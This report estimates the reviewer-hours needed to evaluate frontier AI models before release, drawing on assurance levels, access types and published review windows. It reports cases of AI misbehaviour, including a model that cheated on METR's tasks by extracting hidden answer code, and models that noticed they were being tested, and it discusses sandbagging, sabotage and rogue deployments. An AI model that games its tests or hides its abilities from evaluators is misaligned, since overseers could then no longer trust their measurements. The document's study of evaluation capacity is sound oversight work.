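# Estimating the Reviewer-Hours That Frontier AI Models Need Against the Pace of Their Release

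## External review of frontier models and the arithmetic of reviewer-hours

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An external review is an assessment of such a model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people outside the company that built it. Developers test their own models before release, but they have a financial interest in the result, so governments, customers and investors look to outsiders for a second opinion. The work is skilled and slow, and developers release new models in quick succession. Whether reviewers can keep up depends largely on how many hours the reviews take and how many hours qualified people have available.

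Counting the models "at or near" the frontier requires a cut-off. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set it at one year, so a model is on the frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model that led the field at its release drops out about a year later, even if it is still useful. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than training cost or computing power because capability bears more directly on risk.

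### What reviewers do

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and dates from before the institute took that name in February 2025. Automated tests take the least effort to repeat. Domain experts write questions and a marking scheme, the model answers, and a second model marks the answers. Staff calibrate its marking against that of human experts. Agent tests work in a similar way but use longer tasks. The model gets a set of tools and must, for instance, find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.

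Both kinds of test take most of their labour up front, but expert red teaming has to be repeated for each model. A chemist or security specialist spends hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model or to get past its safeguards. Human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search, are the slowest. UK AISI considered them too time-consuming to run in every domain of concern.

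Reviewers also have to draw out what a model can do, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. They rewrite prompts, train the model further on the task, or build software that lets it use tools and check its work. The institute had not settled how much of this to do for each model, and the work has no natural stopping point. Any estimate of hours per review therefore depends partly on when reviewers decide to stop.

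The institute sorted its methods into tiers, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards. The light tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results look worrying or surprising, staff go on to a standard tier of one to two weeks, with hand-made attacks and some red teaming. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. These are calendar times, so converting them to reviewer-hours requires a known or assumed headcount. Two weeks is 80 working hours for one person, 240 for three people and 1,600 for 20.

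A review can also cover the company that develops the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a developer protects its systems from theft, how its managers make safety decisions, and how it uses models the public never sees. They grade such audits in four assurance levels, and the higher levels take more labour because the auditors accept less on trust. Reviewers cannot yet certify that a system is safe, however many hours they spend. UK AISI thought the science was too young for that, and presented its results as a snapshot of what a system could do and where it was weak.

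### Who reviews, and on what footing

The American counterpart of UK AISI is CAISSI, a Commerce Department testing centre called CAISI until 2026. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities. The number of evaluations doesn't show whether a typical one took two people a week or 20 people a month.

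Outside government, the best-known reviewers are small research organisations. METR, a US non-profit, evaluates frontier models and their developers' risk practices. It has also reviewed a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by its own model. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

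Developers and institutes fill the gaps with contracted specialists, such as biologists or penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Outsiders can see little of this work because, according to Brundage and colleagues, the contracts are usually confidential, and the system cards that developers publish with their models sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. Most evaluators get only the access that an ordinary user has.

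Very little of this work is legally required. In the UK, the institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. When a developer declines a review, the demand for reviewers falls, which makes reviewer capacity look more adequate even though nobody has learned anything about the model.

In the United States, external review is formally voluntary, but less clearly so in practice. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators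 of critical infrastructure.

The window can last at most thirty days and has no minimum length. It ends at the release to partners, which can come well before the public release. The designation depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that raised only biological concerns. The same section rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted entities. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". The administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts with the order's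 voluntary design. In the title of *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. According to Conner, it is still an open question which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from a public rule how many American reviews are due in a year.

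Two further doubts concern the reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. This would take extra time and money, which the author thinks is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. The other doubt is that CAISSI officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't reduce the hours of testing, but a sceptic may give the conclusions less weight if the testers answer to politicians.

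Of the three, only the European Union can compel a developer to submit to evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict the model's availability on the market, and fine the provider. But the Commission doesn't have to carry out a fixed number of evaluations, and it needs qualified people for each one it opens, very possibly the same people the institutes and METR would like to hire.

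### Hours needed, hours available

The estimate uses reviewer-hours, each of which is one hour of work by a person qualified to do that part of the review. A person-year is 1,800 reviewer-hours, assuming an 8-hour day and a 40-hour week.

Hours needed = the sum, over all reviews due in the period, of the hours each review takes

Hours available in a year = number of reviewers × 1,800 × share of their time spent on reviews

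Load = hours needed ÷ hours available

If the load exceeds 1, the work cannot be done. The sum counts reviews rather than models, so if two institutes examine the same model separately, it includes both sets of hours. The formula includes the share of time spent on reviews because reviewers have other duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists CAISSI's duties, which include writing guidelines, helping industry with standards, representing American interests abroad, and assessing foreign models, including one from the Chinese company Z.ai. Counting every employee as a full-time reviewer would greatly overstate the hours available.

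Suppose, for illustration, that 20 reviews fall due in a year and each takes 2,000 hours. The reviews need 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 hours, or about 22 person-years. If 40 reviewers each spend 60 per cent of the year on reviews, they supply 40 × 1,800 × 0.6 = 43,200 hours. The load is 0.93, so the reviewers can just cover the work.

A regulator needs to know that ratio before setting a rule. If the load is 2, a duty to review every model will produce reviews half as thorough as intended, or reviews of only half the models, whatever the rule requires. The Congressional Research Service raises this problem for the American order, noting that the review period may be too short to find the risks and that the resources for the technical work are unclear, since the order relies on existing appropriations.

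Funders need to know how many people to pay for and in which fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of the American centre at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up, arguing that current government capacity is insufficient. The top of the yearly range is more than twice the bottom, and estimating reviewer-hours is one way to choose between them. The estimate can also show where money would not help because there are not yet qualified people to hire.

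A shortage of reviewers delays a developer or leaves it with a review too hurried to catch problems. It may also put the developer at a disadvantage against companies that skip review. Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the burden while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest. Waiting for reviewers adds to that burden.

A load of 0.93 for the year can hide a shortage of one kind of specialist. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 hours in each hypothetical review need a biosecurity specialist, and that only four of the 40 reviewers are qualified. The 20 reviews need 6,000 specialist hours and the four people supply 4,320, a load of 1.39, so they can cover only 14 reviews. The other 36 reviewers have a load of 0.87, but a network-security expert with spare hours cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen is correct.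 The load has to be calculated for each specialism, and the highest one limits how many reviews can be completed.

Uneven timing can also leave too few reviewers. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, or some 170 hours for one person, so a 2,000-hour review inside the American window takes about 12 people working full-time. If five of the 20 developers need reviews in the same month, the work takes nearly 60 people, and there are only 40. A quiet month helps only to the extent that staff can use it to build tests in advance, because red teaming can't start until the models arrive.

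## Choosing how thorough the review must be

The 2,000 hours per review in the last example is an invented figure. Replacing it with a real one requires knowing what the reviewers intend to claim. One success is enough to prove that a model can write a working attack on a known software flaw, and it might come on the first afternoon. Proving that a model gives no useful help with new cyberattacks has no such end point, because reviewers who find nothing know only that any such help was too hard to find with the effort they made.

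A simple calculation links the claim to the hours. Suppose a way round a model's safeguards takes a skilled attacker m hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour of searching. If equally skilled reviewers search for h hours, then:

Chance that they miss it = e^(−h/m)

If a weakness takes m hours to find on average, the chance of missing it is still 37 per cent after m hours and falls to 5 per cent after about 3m hours. So reviewers need about 150 hours to be 95 per cent sure of catching a weakness that takes 50 hours on average, and about 1,500 hours for one that takes 500. Real searches are less regular, since people differ in skill and good ideas run out. If the search needs a kind of access that the reviewers don't have, extra hours won't help.

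### Four levels of assurance

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose can be used to state in advance what a review is meant to establish. Each level has a duration, methods, and a list of problems that auditors could still miss. The levels also differ in how much of a model auditors can see. With black-box access, they send it prompts and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal workings, and white-box access adds all of them.

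| Level | Duration | Access to models | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, several versions, safety filters on or off | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
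| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box, all models | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
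| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full, plus hardware and sites | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team runs its own tests, does some red teaming, reads what the company supplies and interviews a few key staff. The reviewers take most of the company's statements at face value. The paper's sample conclusion, from three weeks of testing, is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This conclusion covers one system and goes out of date quickly.

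AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described, and they look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They read decision records and interview staff in several departments to determine whether the company followed its own rules for a release. They still have to assume that the areas they didn't sample are like the ones they did.

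At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years, brings in subcontractors and reviews large training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 adds separate audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample hardware. Brundage and colleagues have AAL-4 in mind for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

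The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best. Despite the dates in the table, they call AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. Progress since then looks modest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot linked to AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage launched in January 2026. The pilot is testing one way of giving auditors secure access to non-public information. AAL-2 depends on such access, which was apparently still being tested in late August.

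An assurance level narrows the range of reviewer-hours but doesn't determine the exact number. Two auditors working full-time for three weeks spend 240 hours on an AAL-1 audit, while five auditors working full-time for three months spend about 2,600 hours on an audit at the same level.

### Model access, information and time

The value of those hours depends on what the developer gives the reviewers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time. Too little of any of them can produce a false negative, in which reviewers miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

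Reviewers with no access before release have to test the commercial product. Its guardrails can hide the model's capabilities, and its usage limits may keep reviewers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. Black-box access before release is better, especially if it includes a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends heavily on how the reviewers prompt the model.

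Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 1,000 attempts, reviewers who see only outputs need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, they can estimate the rate much more directly. Reviewers may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

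With white-box access, reviewers can examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception and alter that activity directly. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. Those experiments used models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the size of the gain there is unknown. European regulators may be the first to measure it. According to the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give evaluators access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees.

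Reviewers need information from the developer because a low score can have several causes. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) may forbid an answer. Reviewers can check this if they can read the system prompt. A list of the hazardous topics in the training data helps them decide what to test, and the developer's own test records may show that a low score came from weak testing. In practice, reviewers may get much less. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

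In one to three weeks, reviewers can usually apply basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing red-teaming methods. They seldom have time to write new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed, so a software bug that stops the model from finishing a task looks like a lack of ability. Longer reviews also reduce false positives, because reviewers can repeat an alarming result before they report it.

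More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a shortage of another. With log-probabilities, reviewers need fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But some hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, are very hard to find from outputs, however much reviewers know about the training data. Deeper access also typically takes more time to use, so a developer that grants it will usually increase the hours a review takes.

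### The 20-business-day standard

The best-known figure for a minimum testing window comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), published in July 2025, which developers can sign as a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Appendix 3.4 says that evaluation teams should have time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate to the risk and the method. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

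So the 20 days are an example of what would be adequate, and more or less time could also be adequate. Charnock and colleagues quote the passage accurately in one place but elsewhere describe it as a requirement of the Code, which is a stronger reading than the text supports. The appendix covers the developer's own evaluation teams, and a later clause extends the same treatment to outside evaluators. Developers don't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified.

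AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's time requirement as "sufficient time for thorough assessment" and gives no number of days. As summarised, the requirement supports the idea that reviewers need enough time, but it doesn't help in choosing between 20 days and 40.

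The evidence for the 20-day figure is thin. The Code's appendix includes no study or calculation to support it. Charnock and colleagues cite evaluators' experience, including METR's account of the limitations of its tests on OpenAI's o3 model. They add that outside evaluators often get much less time, and that no developer appeared to have given them more than 20 business days. Neither source cites a direct test, such as giving two equally skilled teams the same model, one for 20 days and the other for 40, and comparing what they find. The figure is best read as an informed judgement about the least time a team needs to build a test, run it, fix it and run it again.

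Twenty business days is 160 hours for one person and 1,600 for a team of ten. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "adequate staffing" and lets the developer rely on their word that they do. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of reviewers for every window, so more days mean more expert hours. That's reasonable for comparing windows, but a review organisation can sometimes add people to meet a tight deadline.

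Another clause of the Code implies a much larger effort. Reviewers should be able to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant misusers could. In its provisions on theft, the Code describes a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Ten people working for three months would put in about 5,200 hours, and matching that in 20 business days would take about 33 reviewers. The Code doesn't require reviewers to match attackers hour for hour, and skilled reviewers with deep access should need less time. Still, the comparison suggests that a small team would fall far short of reproducing a determined attack in four weeks.

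The American window leaves even less time for review. The longest review it provides for, about 21 business days, is barely longer than the shortest that the Code's drafters thought suitable for most risks.

### Which risks, and how much of the developer

The Code lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and large-scale manipulation of people. Each needs its own specialists, so adding a risk mainly increases the number of reviewers, not the length of the review. If a team of three spends 20 business days on each risk, one risk takes 480 hours and all four take 1,920, but the review still lasts four weeks if the teams work at the same time. Sharing some work between teams, such as setting up tools for the model, would reduce the total hours somewhat.

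Reviewers also have to decide whether to test the safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers typically assess what a model can do and then whether their safeguards contain it, and outsiders can help with either stage. If a model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards, the review can largely end there. Otherwise, the case for releasing it rests on the safeguards, and reviewers have to attack them. The Code similarly ties the depth of safeguard testing to how much the developer's decision depends on the safeguards working. The early results of a review can therefore change the hours it needs, so any fixed figure per model is an average.

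The widest review also examines the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue for this because auditors can be right about the system they examined but wrong about the company, which they call an abstraction error. Auditors may study the flagship product and never see a riskier internal model. After they leave, the company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a chain of automated steps. A company with a well-protected public service may store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

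These problems call for security auditors and people who can judge how a company makes decisions, most of whom don't test models. Illinois has already chosen this kind of scope. MINT Research reports that a state law signed in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits don't necessarily include fresh tests of a company's newest model, so they can't simply replace model reviews in the count.

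### The case for a short, narrow review

A short review of one risk takes few reviewer-hours, fits more easily into a release schedule and finds the most obvious problems. The developer doesn't have to assign staff to it for months, and reviewers are soon free for the next model. Conclusions about AI systems also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system around the model. Reviewers who spend four months on one version may well report after its replacement has come out. Charnock and colleagues see the same danger even in a 20-day window, because the developer may alter the model before releasing it.

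The Code also allows lighter work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points in a model's life, and these need not meet the full standard in Appendix 3. Developers also do not have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply.

But a short review mostly finds problems that are easy to find. By the calculation at the start of this section, one reviewer working for 20 business days would miss a weakness that takes 500 hours to find about 73 per cent of the time. Three reviewers would still miss it 38 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a good result can also steer a narrow review towards the best-run part of its business. And readers may take "no evidence of danger in three weeks" to mean "safe", which would give them more confidence than the work justifies.

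How much these objections matter depends on how different the model is from earlier ones. If it is a minor update to a thoroughly reviewed model, most of the earlier work still applies and a short check for changes is reasonable. If it is much more capable than its predecessors, the old tests may no longer reach its limits, and a quick, clean result means little. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models, and grey-box access with substantial information for large jumps in capability. They would consider white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. Their time allowances hardly vary, at 20 business days or more for the two lower levels of access and over 20 for the highest, so the difference in labour has to come from the number of reviewers.

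### Limited, moderate and deep reviews

The estimate uses three depths of review. A limited review covers one model and one risk. Reviewers have up to 20 business days and black-box access to versions with and without safeguards. They rely mainly on existing tests, with some expert red teaming. They can then claim that standard methods revealed no serious danger of that kind. This is at the narrow end of AAL-1. Limited reviews of four risks take roughly four times the hours of one.

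A moderate review is in effect an AAL-2 audit of a single release. It covers the model, its safeguards and the developer's decision to release it, for all four of the Code's systemic risks, and lasts two to six months. Reviewers have grey-box access, write new tests for the model, rerun some of the developer's tests and interview staff. They can then claim that the developer's main safety results hold up and that the developer followed its own release rules.

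A deep review covers the whole developer, including its internal models, security, computing and management. Reviewers work inside the company all year with white-box access, and can claim they would probably have noticed a serious problem the company had not disclosed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes some of the arrangements this needs, such as reviewer vetting, company-managed devices and activity logs. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators so they don't grow too close to the company, so new people have to learn the company's systems each time.

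Deep reviews correspond to AAL-3, which reviewers could not yet carry out in full in 2026, so any hours given for them that year are projections. These hours are also counted per developer per year, so they must be divided among the models the developer releases that year before they can be compared with the hours for the other depths. None of the three depths corresponds to AAL-4, because nobody yet has the tools to carry it out.

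## Reading hours out of reviews already done

Most outside reviews with a published description are limited reviews. Reviewers usually report how long they had, or at least when they started, but hardly ever how many people did the work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists many of the durations published in system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and then spot-checked it. The list leaves out reviews whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not be representative.

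In the table below, the entries for 2025 and for GPT-5.5 come mainly from that list. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last two come from METR (2026) and from METR's *Updates*, a dated index of its work. The American centre CAISSI was called CAISI when it did these reviews.

| Reviewer | Model and release date | Time reported | Headcount | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
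| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days' access | Not stated | Autonomous capabilities, early version |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Most work in one week | Not stated | Autonomous capabilities |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Not stated | Autonomous capabilities |
| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | Not stated | Automated AI research, self-replication, sabotage |
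| Microsoft AI Red Team | GPT-5, August 2025 | "Several weeks" | More than 70 | Severe harms, content safety, psychological harms |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Less than a week | Not stated | Misalignment |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | Not stated | Automated AI research and related risks |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | Not stated | Misalignment |
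| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | Not stated | Red teaming |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | Not stated | Sabotage of AI safety research |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | One week for each field | Not stated | Biology; cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | First access 12 days before launch | Not stated | Misalignment; no formal assessment |
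| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 to 9 April | Not stated | Biology and biosecurity |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Software and research capabilities |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Not in METR's index | Not in METR's index | Evaluation before release |

Microsoft's team is the only one in the table whose size is public. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, so its review of GPT-5 was hardly independent.

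METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's report. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. If it counted calendar days, METR had about 11 working days.

The dates are clearer for GPT-5. METR got its first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Twenty working days passed between first access and release, but METR said its evaluation took three weeks, and miclchen could not establish whether METR still had access in the last few days before release.

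Some developers report longer windows. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access that Google DeepMind gave an outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted more than three weeks and up to five. For Grok 4, xAI reported more than five weeks. Five weeks is 25 business days, more than Charnock and colleagues thought any outside evaluator had received. But neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check how the evaluators used the time.

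Evaluations also differ in how much work they involve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" about how far METR could trust its measurements. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again combined test results with the model's reasoning and statements from OpenAI, and projected the model's capabilities six months ahead. A review that only reruns a set of automated tests could take the same two weeks with far fewer people.

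### From days to hours

The conversion multiplies four quantities:

Hours = working days × 8 × number of people × share of their time spent on the review

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from Thursday 2 April to Thursday 9 April 2026. That is eight calendar days, including six working days (five if the team took Good Friday off). Six working days would be 48 hours for one full-time person, 96 for a team of two and 480 for a team of ten.

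The range for every limited review here is two to ten people, and both ends are assumptions. The lower figure has some support from METR's stress tests of company monitoring, which took one person three weeks at Anthropic and two people three weeks at OpenAI. Ten is a guess at the most people a small organisation would put on one model at once.

| Review | Working days | Hours for one person | Hours for 2 people | Hours for 10 people |
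|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4.5 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| METR, o3 and o4-mini | 11–15 | 88–120 | 176–240 | 880–1,200 |
| METR, GPT-5 | 15 | 120 | 240 | 1,200 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 | 80 | 160 | 800 |
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 48 | 96 | 480 |
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 24 | 48 | 240 |
| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.6, each field | 5 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
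| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 6 | 48 | 96 | 480 |

These figures all assume full-time work. The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 also assumes that UK AISI's eight days were calendar days, because testing began on 13 November 2025 and eight working days would have run up to 24 November, the day Anthropic released the model.

A limited review therefore took between about 50 and 1,200 hours. The unknown headcount accounts for a factor of five in that range, and the length of the window for another factor of five.

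Developers often use several reviewers for one model, so the total per model is higher. For Claude Opus 4.6, the one UK AISI test and two CAISI tests with a stated length add up to between 208 and 1,040 hours. That excludes Apollo's work and any other testing by the two institutes, whose assessments together covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, safeguards and misalignment.

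For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute lists nine outside groups, including one from Microsoft, and the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. If each of the other eight groups assigned between two people for one week and ten people for three weeks, together they spent 640 to 9,600 hours. Microsoft's 70 experts add 560 hours if each worked a single day and 8,400 if each worked full-time for three weeks. The total is therefore between 1,200 and 18,000 hours. Knowing Microsoft's headcount but not its hours leaves its estimate about as uncertain as that for the other groups, since both ranges span a factor of 15.

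Anthropic ran one of the few studies whose participant hours can be estimated without guessing the headcount. It gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours each, over three days, to write detailed reports on new biological procedures. Some could use Claude Opus 4.6 and the rest had only the internet. The participants spent at most 400 hours on one question about one kind of risk. That total excludes the unstated time that several experts spent grading the reports and others spent designing the study. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists probe the model for help with biological weapons, but it doesn't give their hours.

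Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it presumably has at least a rough record of what it bought. Publishing the hours would take little effort. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, so there may be no invoices to consult.

### When the time ran out

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days before the release. Apollo said it had less time than that, according to miclchen.

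In the preliminary tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo added that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

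UK AISI reached a conclusion with three working days of access to an early version of the same model. Its testers placed the model in simulated work inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research, and found no instance of sabotage. They could also compare it with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, presumably because they already had most of the tasks. They reported that they tried a limited number of scenarios and tested no other route to harm.

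In UK AISI's tests the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from about 11 per cent for each of the two older models, but Apollo reported high levels of such remarks. Both may be right, because the teams used different tests and possibly different versions of the model. UK AISI also found that the model was better than its predecessors at telling a test from real use when asked. A sensible next experiment would have been to test whether the model was hiding that awareness, but three days was too little time to run it.

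Anthropic had earlier given UK AISI and Apollo less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it described as "fairly short notice". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days, which he thinks is too little time.

Anthropic's own testers were also short of time. The company used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, though it doesn't think Opus 4.6 did. For infrastructure and timing reasons, staff also skipped three of the 40 hacking challenges in a public benchmark.

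In another of Anthropic's studies, the time allowed may have affected the result. Experts used a Claude model to help them write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders scored the protocols. The average score was 0.50 for experts who had two days with Claude Opus 4, 0.52 for those who had three days with Opus 4.6, and 0.61 for those who had four days with Opus 4.5. The scores rise with the number of days, not with the order in which the models were released. Because the model and the time changed together, nobody can separate their effects, and Anthropic says only that the different conditions may explain some of the difference.

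A review can also fall short for reasons other than haste. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

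METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. METR would have needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, which somebody has to write before the model arrives. More hours on the existing tasks would probably not have helped much.

### Four companies in one exercise

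METR's largest documented review covered companies instead of single releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR staff assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May.

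Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent all four companies a draft a week before planned publication. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the exercise silently before approving a disclosure.

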